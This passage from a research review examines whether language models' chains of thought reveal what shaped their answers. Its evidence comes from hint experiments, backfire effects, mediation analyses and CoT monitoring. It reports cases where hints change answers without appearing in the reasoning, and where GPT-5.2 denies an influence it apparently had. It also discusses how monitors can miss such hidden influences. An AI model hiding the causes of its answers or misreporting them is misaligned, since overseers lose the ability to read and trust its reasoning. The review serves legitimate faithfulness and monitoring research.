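The median of zero is not proof that rejecting a hint cancels its influence. With reasoning on and no hint, the models saved the larger group in 97% of cases, so many comparisons had little room to change. Some answers in each category also moved a long way, which a median does not show.

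Cases where the model never mentioned the hint are the most difficult for anyone monitoring its reasoning, and some of these answers still changed strongly. Each comparison uses about eight answers with the hint and eight without, so small changes are often noise, but noise is less likely to explain large ones. The large changes agree with Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a hint can influence an answer without appearing in the chain of thought, although the audit cannot show whether the influence passed through the reasoning.

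### Reasoning changes which hints work

The audit's earlier version, *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence*, used only the triage task and concluded that reasoning reduces average sensitivity to hints. The addition of BBQ changed that conclusion. Reasoning increased average sensitivity on BBQ in three of the four models that the researchers tested both ways, and the result depended heavily on the kind of hint:

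| Kind of hint | Effect of reasoning on triage | Effect of reasoning on BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Social pressure (user preference, emotional appeal, role-play) | Down 65% on average | Down 5% to 26% |
| Survey, hearsay, appeal to what a helpful assistant would do | Weaker | Stronger |
| Three worked examples | Up 223% | Up 251% |

The figures are changes in the size of the log-odds shift, regardless of which way the answer moved. Blandfort and colleagues describe the BBQ result for social pressure as roughly flat. On DailyDilemmas, reasoning did not clearly reduce average sensitivity. User preferences and emotional appeals were the strongest hints there.

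The models' reasoning suggests why worked examples gained so much influence. Models tended to discount social pressure on principle but treated examples as evidence of a hidden rule. Grok identified the pattern in examples that favoured right-handed people, then looked for a reason why right-handedness might be more valuable. DeepSeek inferred from examples that favoured the rich that the task gave them priority. Reasoning about the prompt could therefore make a model resist one hint and follow another.

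### Asking the model about the hint

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their decision and whether it had worked. A second model classified the replies. In 78% of 5,200 trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the models named the hint but denied that it had affected their choice. They admitted an effect in 22%, and almost always noticed the hint.

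Nearly all of these trials came from GPT-5.2, which denied that the hint had an effect in 83% of its triage trials and 75% of its BBQ trials. DeepSeek acknowledged that the hint had affected its choice 92% of the time, but that figure comes from a single combination of hint and group, with 100 trials.

Blandfort and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 recognises the attempt to influence it but not its own contrary reaction. The 78% figure does not establish that there were that many false denials, because a significant backfire is measured over a whole set of trials, and the hint may not have affected most of the individual answers. For example, when the share of runs that saved the old fell from 42% to 26%, the hint may have changed only 16 answers in every 100. GPT-5.2 would then have been right to deny an effect in the other 84.

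In one published reply, for example, GPT-5.2 was given a hint that favoured elderly people, chose the other group, and explained that it had saved three people instead of two. With no hint, the model chose the larger group more than 95% of the time on questions about age, so it would very probably have given the same answer anyway.

GPT-5.2 also often denied that the hint had an effect when it had worked as intended. On triage, it did so in 69% of those trials, compared with 83% when the hint backfired. The gap was much wider on BBQ, 21% against 75%, which is better evidence that the model is less willing or less able to report a hint's influence when its answers move away from the option the hint favours. The models gave these replies after answering and had written no chain of thought, so the replies do not show whether a reasoning model would report a backfire while reasoning.

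### Backfire in other experiments

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) reports a similar result for moral dilemmas that models answered on a seven-point scale. Each model answered, read arguments from three copies of itself, and answered again. When all three argued against its first answer, GPT-5.4's probability for that answer fell by 0.38, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by 0.22 and GPT-5.4-mini's by 0.25. GPT-4o's confidence rose more when two copies opposed it and one agreed (+0.27) than when all three agreed (+0.13).

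Those rises may not all be reactions to the opposing arguments, because the researchers describe no comparison in which the model answered twice without reading them. In another of their experiments, models read a single argument for a position different from their own, and every model's average answer moved toward that position, even when the two positions were far apart.

Instructions meant to prevent sycophancy can also overcorrect. In *SWAY* (2026), telling Claude Haiku and Claude Opus not to be sycophantic made them disagree with the user more than they did without the instruction. This compares prompts with and without the instruction, so it does not show that the user's opinion alone pushed the models' answers away from it.

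Backfire appears to be uncommon elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested how well language models could change one another's opinions and found a low rate of shifts in the wrong direction for every model. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a study of training models to report a hint's influence, Hase and Potts (2026) used factual questions with two options. Hints such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key turned gpt-oss-120b away from the answer they favoured less often than two runs without any hint disagreed, which happened in 4% of cases.

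Hints from an untrustworthy source were an exception. When a bully endorsed a wrong answer that gpt-oss-120b had given without the hint, the model switched to the correct answer 23.3% of the time. Some of these switches would have happened anyway, since a model is probably less certain on questions it gets wrong. Rejecting a bully's answer can also be a sensible use of the prompt, because when a source is usually wrong, its endorsement of one option on a two-option question is evidence for the other.

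## What mechanisms could set the reasoning against the prompt?

No one has yet tested a mechanism on cases where the prompt and the reasoning push the answer in opposite directions. Studies of hints, altered reasoning, filler text and small models trained from scratch suggest six ways the two could come to push an answer differently.

A full explanation of opposed effects must cover both why a hint makes its option more likely when the reasoning stays the same and why the reasoning written after the hint makes that option less likely. Most of the six mechanisms explain only one of these effects.

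| Proposed mechanism | What it would explain | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt acts directly on the answer | A positive direct effect | Hints, measured only as total effects |
| The model returns to its usual answer while reasoning | A zero or negative indirect effect | None designed for it |
| The answer step copies a stated answer | A strong pull from whichever text states an answer near the end | Solutions with altered final lines |
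| The model works around reasoning that looks wrong | A weak measured effect of the reasoning | Additions with altered digits |
| Reasoning separates worked examples from the answer | A weak direct effect of those examples | Filler text in place of reasoning |
| Training favours the easier source | The balance between the two routes | Small models trained from scratch |

### The prompt acts directly on the answer

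The model can still attend to the hint when it answers, so the hint could raise the score of the option it suggests, whatever the reasoning has concluded. If the hint always added the same amount to that score, its direct effect in log-odds would be the same after any chain of thought, and the interaction between hint and reasoning would be zero on that scale.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues found a regularity that looks like this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026). They gave three small reasoning models four-option exam questions and added a sentence saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain option was correct. For each of 800 pairings of a question with a suggested option, they sampled 200 or 500 answers with each hint and the same number without a hint.

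On average, a hint raised the log-odds of its option by roughly the same amount for any starting probability between 10% and 90%. The professor's hint had the largest effect, and the friend's and the dog's had nearly equal effects. The relative probabilities of the other three options stayed about the same. The effect varied a lot between questions, but questions sensitive to the dog's hint were usually sensitive to the friend's too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89.

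These are total effects, because the models wrote new reasoning for every answer. Some of the influence passed through that reasoning. For example, Qwen 3.5-2B wrote in one chain of thought that it had to trust the dog's intuition.

A constant push at the answer step would not normally produce this pattern either. Suppose that, without a hint, 30% of a model's chains of thought lead to C with probability 0.99 and the rest do so with probability 0.01. The model then answers C about 30% of the time. A hint that adds 2 to the log-odds of C at the answer step, without changing the reasoning, raises this to only about 35%, a shift of 0.2 in log-odds. The shift would be about 0.5 if 10% of the chains led to C, and about 0.1 if 70% did.

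When the reasoning usually decides the answer, a fixed push at the end has a small effect that shrinks as the starting probability rises. In Qwen and Google's Gemma 4-E2B, the dog hint shifted the log-odds by 2 or more on average. Either the reasoning often left the answer open, the direct push was very large, or the hint also changed the reasoning.

The models also responded only weakly to the source's stated reliability. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time carries no information, so a model that took the description at face value should not move. Qwen and Gemma moved towards the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising it from 5% to 95% increased the shift by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, whereas Bayes' rule gives an increase of 5.89. When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model,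 the shift was still about +0.44.

The effect depends a great deal on what the sentence means, not merely on which option it names. A professor's statement that the answer was *not* a certain option moved Qwen by −3.1 and Gemma by −1.5. The models apparently used a plain denial much better than a low accuracy figure.

If the prompt acts directly, a model's decision might be predictable before the model has reasoned. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this in four reasoning models that had to refuse or comply with harmful and harmless requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the eventual decision from the first token of the reasoning. It was right 76% to 88% of the time, where chance is 50%. The first word alone predicted very little. Within the prompt, the signal stayed weak until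 the last few positions and then rose sharply.

Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at different points and sampled eight responses from each point. After 20% of the reasoning, responses from the same point nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The researchers then compared each model with its thinking switched on and off, and 70% to 97% of requests got the same majority decision both ways.

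Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought appeared to shift from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. But 71% to 92% of these shifts had no significant effect on the decision, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of responses already reached the same decision. When a shift did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested.

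The comparison with thinking switched off is the best evidence here that the prompt is usually enough to determine the decision. A probe shows that information about the decision is present, but not that it causes the decision. The agreement after 20% of the reasoning could come from that early reasoning as much as from the prompt.

Refusals may also be unusually easy to decide early. In an arithmetic test, *The Last Word Often Wins* stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own solutions and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after the first step and 56% after the whole solution. Ri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which early prediction was much weaker on harder questions.

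None of this explains a negative indirect effect. If the prompt had already settled the decision, the indirect effect through the reasoning would be close to zero. The prompt's direct influence on the answer can explain a positive direct effect, but something else has to make the indirect effect negative.

### The model returns to its usual answer while reasoning

In the planet question, the reasoning could push the answer away from the hint without containing any argument against it. With metadata pointing to C, the model might compare the rotation periods just as it does without metadata and reach B again. It might then use the metadata only when it writes the answer, and pick C.

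Under this account, the indirect effect is negative only if the second chain of thought supports B more firmly than the first, perhaps because the conflicting metadata led the model to check its work. If both support B equally firmly, exchanging them has an indirect effect of zero.

The most direct candidate explanation for the negative indirect effect of metadata on Qwen-3-32B is that reasoning returns the model to its usual answer. Zaman and Srivastava always hinted at an option the model had not picked on the plain question, so any reasoning that favored the usual answer more strongly worked against the hint. This account predicts that the opposition would disappear if the metadata pointed to the usual answer, because the same reasoning would then support the hint, but their experiment included no such hints.

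A model might also generate explicit arguments against a hint, as some did in response to hints about whom to save. Such arguments cannot easily explain the Qwen result, because Zaman and Srivastava excluded chains of thought that contained words related to the hint. Any arguments against the hint in the remaining chains must have been less explicit.

Some evidence suggests that a model's answer can draw on the prompt while its reasoning points to a different answer. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models examples of an unstated rule and asked them to apply it to a new case. On MiniSCAN, a set of such puzzles with made-up languages, the models answered 16.65% correctly when they wrote out their reasoning. In separate tests of working out the rule and applying a given rule, the models succeeded at both on only 5.32% of the puzzles.

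Zheng and colleagues conclude that the answer comes from both the explicit reasoning and an implicit recognition of the pattern, similar to what the model does when it answers at once. This recognition can produce the right answer even when the reasoning is faulty. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers tested the two abilities in separate runs, and the figures roughly matched on a second set of puzzles about lists of numbers. This case is the reverse of the planet example, because the prompt leads to the right answer and the reasoning to a wrong one.

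The account cannot hold for every hint. When researchers moved reasoning written after a professor's hint into a prompt without the hint, it usually shifted the model gradually towards the professor's answer, though they had selected chains that ended with that answer. Reasoning seems more likely to return to the model's usual answer when the hint is in metadata, because the model can leave metadata out of its reasoning and still read it when it answers.

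### The answer step copies a stated answer

A chain of thought often ends with a line such as "so the answer is B". If the answer step mostly copies that line, the steps before it matter only because they led the model to write it. *The Last Word Often Wins* tested this by combining correct or wrong steps with a correct or wrong final line in solutions to school mathematics problems. Qwen 2.5-3B then gave the correct answer at these rates:

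| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

Wrong steps caused a drop of only 5 percentage points when the final line was right, while a wrong final line caused a drop of 60 points when the steps were right. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

Many earlier studies tested which parts of a chain of thought matter by inserting errors and measuring the loss of accuracy. In Qwen 2.5-3B, errors in the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 points when that part contained the final answer line. When the researcher removed only that line, the same kind of error lowered accuracy by 4 points. The results of such studies may therefore reflect where the answer was written rather than which part of the computation was important.

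The position of the stated answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer 59% of the time when it appeared at the end of a correct solution, but 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question and the final line was removed. Li and colleagues likewise found that answers depend heavily on the last line of the reasoning and on the order of the input.

Copying could produce a negative indirect effect if the hint changes how clearly the reasoning states its conclusion. Suppose the original reasoning stops after finding that Jupiter probably has the shortest day, while the reasoning written with the metadata ends "so the answer is B". The second version would make C less likely under the plain prompt, even if its argument were no better. If this is the cause, deleting any concluding line from both chains of thought should remove most of the indirect effect.

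Copying explains the direct effect less well. Metadata also states an answer explicitly, but in the prompt, and the header result suggests that models largely ignore an answer placed before the question. Yet metadata made Qwen-3-32B switch its answer on about three-quarters of the StrategyQA questions. The label may matter, since metadata labelled as an answer key is more persuasive than a bare header. A worked arithmetic solution also leaves less doubt about the answer than an argument about general knowledge does.

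Model size is another difficulty. In the strictest version of the test, models with 7 billion parameters followed a wrong final line almost every time, Phi-4 (14 billion) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. The model with the negative indirect effect also has 32 billion parameters, but it is from a newer generation and the study did not test it. Larger models seem better able to reject a final line that contradicts sound steps. They may still follow a chain of thought whose steps and conclusion agree, and Qwen3-32B repeated outdated reasoning in most of Li and colleagues' conflicts.

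### The model works around reasoning that looks wrong

If a model copies whatever number its reasoning gives, it should still do so when that number is altered. Kang, Musker and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often did not (*Schrödinger’s CoT*, 2026). They gave it additions of two three-digit numbers and standardised its reasoning so that only the numbers varied. For 111 + 435, the chain of thought adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. It then gives the sum as 546 and repeats it in a reminder to output only that number.

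The researchers changed one digit at a time and checked the next number the model wrote. Across the steps they tested, that number followed from the change 39.3% of the time on average. In the simplest step, the model only has to copy the finished sum into the next sentence. When the researchers altered that sum, the model copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

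The original sum must have come from somewhere else, and the reasoning repeats most numbers several times. In the step that adds 30 to 511, the number 511 appears twice. Changing only the second copy changed the result 21.1% of the time, changing only the first did so 9.4% of the time, and changing both did so every time. The pattern was similar for the answer given to the user. Altering only the last mention of the sum never changed the answer, but altering the last two did so in 99.2% of cases.

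When the copies disagree, the model seems to rely mostly on earlier text, including the two numbers it must add. Its output probabilities show that it often computes both the original and the altered result, giving more weight to one. This is probably the closest anyone has come to observing two competing routes within a single answer, although the competition comes from an inserted error rather than a hint.

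When the model was allowed to continue writing after a digit was altered, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled cases. In 13.3%, it followed the error through the working but still wrote the right sum. In one such case, its working gave 601, but it then wrote the correct sum, 901. In another 10%, it added an unnecessary step that brought the working back to the right answer, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

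Kang and colleagues ran two more experiments on the step that adds 30 to 511, to test whether the model normally relies on its written steps and abandons them only when something looks wrong.

The first used layer patching. A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, so the researchers could leave the written text alone and replace the internal activity for one number at a chosen layer with activity from a run with a different number. The model mostly wrote the altered result when they made this change in layers 5 to 19, and mostly wrote the original result when they made it earlier or later.

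They propose that the early layers mark a number as suspect. A change made after that stage escapes the marking and affects the result, unless it comes so late that the model's output is already determined. Replacing the activity in every layer up to a certain point gave nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the mark is in the processing of the altered number itself.

The second experiment used frozen attention. The researchers recorded which earlier tokens the model attended to in 20 unaltered additions, then imposed these attention patterns on the additions with an altered digit. This prevented the model from looking away from the suspect number. The table shows how often it then wrote the altered result:

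| Attention | Altered result |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from additions with an altered digit | 14.7% |
| Frozen, from unaltered additions | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control. If freezing attention simply confused the model, both frozen conditions should have raised the rate. Only the patterns from unaltered additions raised it, which supports the idea that the model redirects its attention when a number looks wrong.

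The explanation is less secure for other steps. In the step that copies the finished sum, freezing attention in either way made the altered result less common. In the first addition, the model often wrote other numbers that resembled the original or the altered result. Subtracting a direction in the model's internal activity associated with doubt raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%. But altered digits did not, on average, push the activity in that direction, so it is unclear how the model marks a suspect number.

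### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues warn that a researcher who changed only the written digit would conclude that the model used the previous number about a fifth of the time. When attention is held in its ordinary pattern, the figure is nearly three-quarters. Changing only the digit seems to understate the role of the reasoning because the change itself led the model to stop relying on it.

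Earlier work found that when researchers disable one component of a model, others can take over its task, so the model's behaviour stays the same. A small error is enough to trigger the switch in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, and that switch changes whether the written steps explain the answer. Interventions can also mislead in the other direction by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

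The 73.3% figure comes from imposing attention patterns recorded on other problems, so it is not the rate in unaltered runs either. A researcher has to change something to learn how much an unaltered run depends on a step, and the change may alter that dependence. The same problem affects the test in which Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing. If the model openly corrects an error, this shows how it handles the error, but not how it would have used the step without the error.

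Crossed pairings are also interventions, so this problem applies to every measurement of direct and indirect effects. It is probably milder when the researcher replaces the whole chain of thought, because the new text is internally consistent. GPT-OSS-20B always followed an altered 511 when both copies matched. This difference in consistency would also help explain why models often recover from one faulty step but mostly follow complete reasoning written for an older version of the evidence.

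Replacement reasoning can be internally consistent and still conflict with its new prompt. The model might then discount the reasoning and answer from the question instead. If the question alone favours the usual answer more strongly than the original reasoning did, the hinted option would lose probability and the measured indirect effect would be negative. The mismatch between reasoning and prompt would have caused that result, even though the reasoning did not push against the hint in the run where the model wrote it.

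More often, a model that discounts the replaced reasoning should show an indirect effect closer to zero, which would make both real opposition and real support harder to detect. The evidence so far comes mainly from one model doing easy sums. In a smaller set of tests on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the written steps controlled the next number much more often.

### Reasoning separates the examples from the answer

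Some hints are worked examples, like the solved questions marked with black squares. Models learn from such examples most easily when the new question and its answer come right after them. A long chain of thought puts more text between the examples and the answer, which could weaken the examples' direct effect and give the reasoning relatively more influence.

Zheng and colleagues proposed this after finding that reasoning made sixteen language models worse at inferring rules from examples. Across nine sets of puzzles, the models scored 5.1 percentage points higher when they answered without reasoning first. On the two sets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened with more examples.

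The researchers had models write irrelevant text before answering, to separate the effect of distance from the effect of content. The models recited one, two, four or eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer. The main exception was the countdown on one set of language puzzles, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400.

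The researchers also moved the model's written reasoning ahead of the examples, so that it no longer separated the examples from the answer. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary reasoning, even though the model had the same text available.

The distance that reasoning puts between the examples and the answer is only part of the explanation. On two of the puzzle sets, irrelevant text did less harm than real reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. Reasoning placed before the examples still gave worse results than no reasoning. Zheng and colleagues attribute the rest of the loss to wrong rules that the models infer in their reasoning. If so, the content of the reasoning also pushed the answer away from what the examples showed.

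The study measured accuracy and used no misleading hints, so applying its result to opposed effects is an inference. If distance is the mechanism, a hint made of examples should lose direct influence as the reasoning gets longer. Distance doesn't explain why the reasoning would favour a different option, so on its own it can weaken the direct effect but cannot reverse the indirect one.

Two findings about hints also fit the distance explanation poorly. When black squares marked the hinted answer, Qwen-3-32B often abandoned that answer even with three dots in place of its reasoning, which left almost no distance between the hint and the answer. Something other than distance must therefore have made the squares' direct effect weak. In the audit by Blandfort and colleagues, worked examples had more influence when models reasoned. Examples can evidently shape the reasoning enough to outweigh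 any influence they lose by being further from the answer.

### Training favours the easier source

Training could also determine how much the answer depends on the prompt and how much on the reasoning. A model learns to use whatever helps it predict the right answer or earn reward for it. If the prompt is a more reliable guide than the written reasoning, the model may learn to write the reasoning without using it.

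Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced this in three-layer transformers. Each training example was a short chain such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Here 2 × 9 − 19 is the prompt, 18 − 19 is the reasoning and 96 is the answer. In a chosen share of the examples, the researchers replaced a number in the prompt or the reasoning with a random one but kept the final answer correct.

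One experiment replaced the first number in a trained model's written step and checked whether the answer changed, to see whether the model was using the step or the prompt. When few training examples had a faulty step, the answer followed the step. Above a certain proportion of faulty examples, the models began to compute the answer from the prompt but still wrote the step. The switch was sharp, and its threshold depended on how reliable the prompt was.

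The models' choice of source seems to have depended on simplicity as well as reliability. Getting the answer from the written step takes one operation, while getting it from the prompt takes two, and training seems to favour the simpler rule when both work about equally well. When the researchers added another operation to the prompt, the models tolerated more faults in the written step before they stopped using it.

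The source the model relied on also changed during training. In one run, with faults in 1% of the prompts and 10% of the steps, the model first relied on the written step. It then entered an uncertain phase, giving nearly random answers whenever the prompt and the step disagreed. By the end it relied on the prompt. When faults were equally common in both, it stayed in the uncertain phase. Wang and colleagues interpret the uncertainty as an internal check that the two sources agree, which might be a simple form of the error detection seen in GPT-OSS-20B.

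They also compare a hint to a shortcut, such as a multiplication by zero that reveals the answer, and conclude that shortcuts encourage a model to skip the written step. This is hard to assess because they report that answers stayed unchanged less often on the shortcut questions after a random change to the step. By their own definition, that would indicate less skipping.

The experiments cover training by next-token prediction, but not the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Guo and colleagues studied the effect of rewards on another small model. Some of its prompts named a source that favoured one answer, either an informative source or one that carried no information. They rewarded the model equally for following either source and penalised it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Afterwards the model also shifted substantially towards the uninformative source's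 answer, though the informative source still had the larger effect.

Their analysis splits the final effect of a hint, in log-odds, into three parts:

final effect = A + B − C

Here A is the hint's effect before the reward training, B is how much training raised the option on the hinted prompt, and C is how much it raised the same option on the plain prompt. Suppose the hint had no effect at first, and training then added 1.67 with the hint and 0.50 without it. The measured effect of the hint would be 1.17.

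The last part matters because training can change a model's answers to prompts that were not in the training data. In one version of the experiment, the effects of the two sources correlated at about 0.8 across questions, which made some questions look naturally more sensitive to hints. After the researchers added C back, the correlation fell to 0.32. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from changes in the answers to plain prompts. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this happened in the larger models they tested, because they had no access to earlier stages of those models' training.

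Both experiments explain how a model could come to rely on the prompt, but neither produced reasoning that opposed a hint. Rewarding only the final answer might produce such reasoning, because the model could learn to answer with the hinted option while still solving the question in its reasoning as before. Some of Claude's reasoning looked like this after Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong hinted answers, but Anthropic did not measure direct and indirect effects.

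### Do the two routes use the same internal features?

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that the prompt and the reasoning meet inside the model, although several of the accounts above treat them as separate routes to the answer. The paper compares five language models answering the same question directly and after a chain of thought. It does so with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

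The study identified the features that were active in both the direct run and the run with reasoning at the point where the model gives its answer. Removing these shared features from the direct run lowered the answer's probability nearly as much as removing the same number of the most active features. Removing randomly chosen features that the two runs did not share had almost no effect. Removing the shared features from the run with reasoning also lowered the answer's probability considerably.

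The drop was usually largest when the researchers changed the middle-to-late layers. The overlap between the two runs predicted the size of the drop poorly, since a large drop was only about 8% more likely when overlap was high than across all questions. Some features that mattered for the answer did not correspond to anything the model had written in its reasoning.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model uses one system to answer from the prompt and an entirely different one to answer from its reasoning. However, the researchers used only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed. Some of the shared features may therefore represent the answer the model was about to give in both runs, rather than a shared way of reaching it.

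The prompt and the reasoning can also have opposite effects on the same feature. In the planet example, the metadata could make a feature that favours C more active while the reasoning makes it less active, and the answer would depend on which effect was stronger.

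## When does stated reasoning explain an answer?

In the planet question, the metadata points to C, the chain of thought argues for B without mentioning the metadata, and the model answers C. Whether that reasoning explains the answer depends on the standard, and researchers have used three. The disclosure standard requires the reasoning to mention whatever changed the answer. The causal standard requires it to help cause the answer. The observer standard requires it to let a reader predict the model's behaviour or catch it misbehaving.

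Opposed effects show that the causal standard needs a further condition, which is that the reasoning must push towards the answer the model gave.

### The reasoning must mention what changed the answer

Barez, Wu and colleagues make the fullest case for disclosure in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and no relevant cause of the answer is left out.

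One of their examples is a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without citing the hint. A reader would mistake this for an addition error and look for the fault in the wrong place. They also imagine a self-driving car that registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and states in its reasoning that there are no obstacles. Engineers who trusted the reasoning would try to repair the wrong part of the system.

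Many researchers trust a chain of thought to explain a model's answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The proportion was higher for medical papers (16 of 42) and papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27).

They do not expect the text to match the model's internal computation one to one, and they accept that an incomplete chain of thought can still be informative. This does not settle how much a model may omit, but a hint that changed the answer is a strong candidate for inclusion.

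### The reasoning must help cause the answer

Zaman and Srivastava reply that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete but still faithful. A transformer does many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single line of text, so any written account must leave something out, though what it includes may still be accurate. The hint test can also wrongly pass a chain of thought that mentions a hint which had no influence. They conclude that the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful but narrower than faithfulness.

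In the three small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. A second test on these chains involved retraining the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checking whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. But the model gave these answers without a chain of thought. The result therefore shows that the answer depended on knowledge expressed in the step, which the model could have used without reading what it had written.

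The mediation analysis is better evidence for their view, because it shows that reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also distinguish a causal chain of thought, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, and regard the first as partial transparency. Both groups accept that reasoning can affect an answer and still omit something important. They differ over what to call such reasoning and what to assume by default. Barez and colleagues would not rely on it without further checks, whereas Zaman and Srivastava would not consider an omission alone enough to call it unfaithful.

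### Does the model mention the hint if it has more chances?

If models omit hints because a chain of thought compresses the underlying computation, some of their other attempts at the same question should mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with a measure they call faithful@k. They sampled 128 chains of thought per question and kept the n chains that ended in the hinted answer. If c of these acknowledge the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains does so is:

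faithful@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

They averaged this score over questions, leaving out those where too few chains ended in the hinted answer. For example, if 40 chains end in the hinted answer and 4 of them acknowledge the hint, the score is 0.10 for k = 1 and 0.88 for k = 16.

With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the scores of the two small Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. All three models' scores barely rose with the metadata and black squares hints. The exception was Qwen-3-32B, whose score on StrategyQA rose with every hint, although less with metadata and black squares than with the professor.

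Faithful@k may pick out favourable samples, because a larger k gives a model that is only occasionally open about the hint more chances to mention it. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure cannot rule this out for a single question, but they think the overall pattern is evidence against it. The score rises steadily with k, and it rises much more for some hints than for others, whereas they would expect random acknowledgement to produce similar growth for all hints.

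Neither point is convincing. Under the formula, the score can never fall as k increases, so a steady rise is not evidence of any particular cause. Different rates of random acknowledgement would also produce very different curves. The example above reaches 0.88 with a rate of one in ten, while a rate of one in a thousand would give less than 0.02 at k = 16, which would look flat on a graph.

Errors by the judge model add up in the same way. Zaman and Srivastava compared the judge's labels with their own and found that only 36% of the chains it labeled as acknowledging the hint did so. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of chains would produce a score of about 0.28 at k = 16 even if the model never acknowledged the hint. The flat curves suggest that such mistakes were rare for metadata and black squares. They are more likely with the professor hint, because a chain can name the professor without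 giving the professor's opinion as a reason.

Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that tight token limits explain much of the apparent unfaithfulness. But sampling more chains does not give any single chain more tokens. In Anthropic's hint test, the chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Hase and Potts later trained a model to acknowledge hints far more often, while its average reasoning length fell from 137 words to 133. These chains may still be fairly described as incomplete, but lack of space is probably not the main reason they omit the hint.

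Someone who reads a single transcript gets only the score for k = 1. Running the prompt 16 times might reveal the hint, but it takes about 16 times as much compute.

### The reasoning must help an observer

The observer standard is more practical. Korbak and colleagues are concerned that many risks of advanced AI agents come from their opacity. They argue that prompting a model to think out loud puts more of the relevant computation into words that people can read. A monitor can use this text even when it doesn't fully explain the answer. For example, it can flag a plan to cheat on a test even if the text omits other causes of the behaviour.

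To meet this standard, the reasoning has to give the monitor information it would not otherwise have. Li and colleagues, in their paper on separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability, gave a GPT-5.4 monitor 22 cases in which the prompt included a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. The monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the answer in all 22. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, because the model gave the hinted answer whenever the claim had changed its answer and the correct answer in all other cases. The test therefore does not show that the reasoning helped the monitor.

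Their other experiment shows that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. A jury of three OpenAI models judged another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but it chose the right label for only 42% of analyses by DeepSeek-14B. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Two people judging the same analyses agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either of them, so the low accuracy seems at least partly due to the jury.

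### Four cases

Reasoning that lowers the chance of the answer a model gave does not explain that answer, even though the reasoning has a causal effect. Similarly, a brake changes a car's speed but does not explain why the car moved forward.

The planet question can illustrate the four combinations of a hint that the reasoning does or does not mention and an indirect effect that is positive or negative. In each case the metadata points to C and the model answers C:

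| | Reasoning makes C more likely | Reasoning makes C less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the metadata | Says the metadata gives C and treats this as a reason to choose it | Says the metadata gives C but looks wrong, and argues for B |
| Does not mention the metadata | Misremembers Saturn's rotation period and argues for C | Compares the periods correctly and argues for B |

When the reasoning cites the metadata as a reason for C and makes C more likely, it meets all three standards.

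If the reasoning mentions the metadata, rejects it and argues for B, it will pass the hint test if the judge looks for any mention, but not if the judge requires the model to describe the hint's influence, as Chua and Evans did. The text is misleading about what the metadata did, but an observer can at least learn from it where to look.

The dispute over incompleteness is mainly about reasoning that gives the wrong period for Saturn and never mentions the metadata. The wrong period explains why the model chose C, but the reasoning doesn't show why the model got the period wrong. This case meets the causal standard and is probably the hardest for a monitor to catch, because it looks like an honest mistake.

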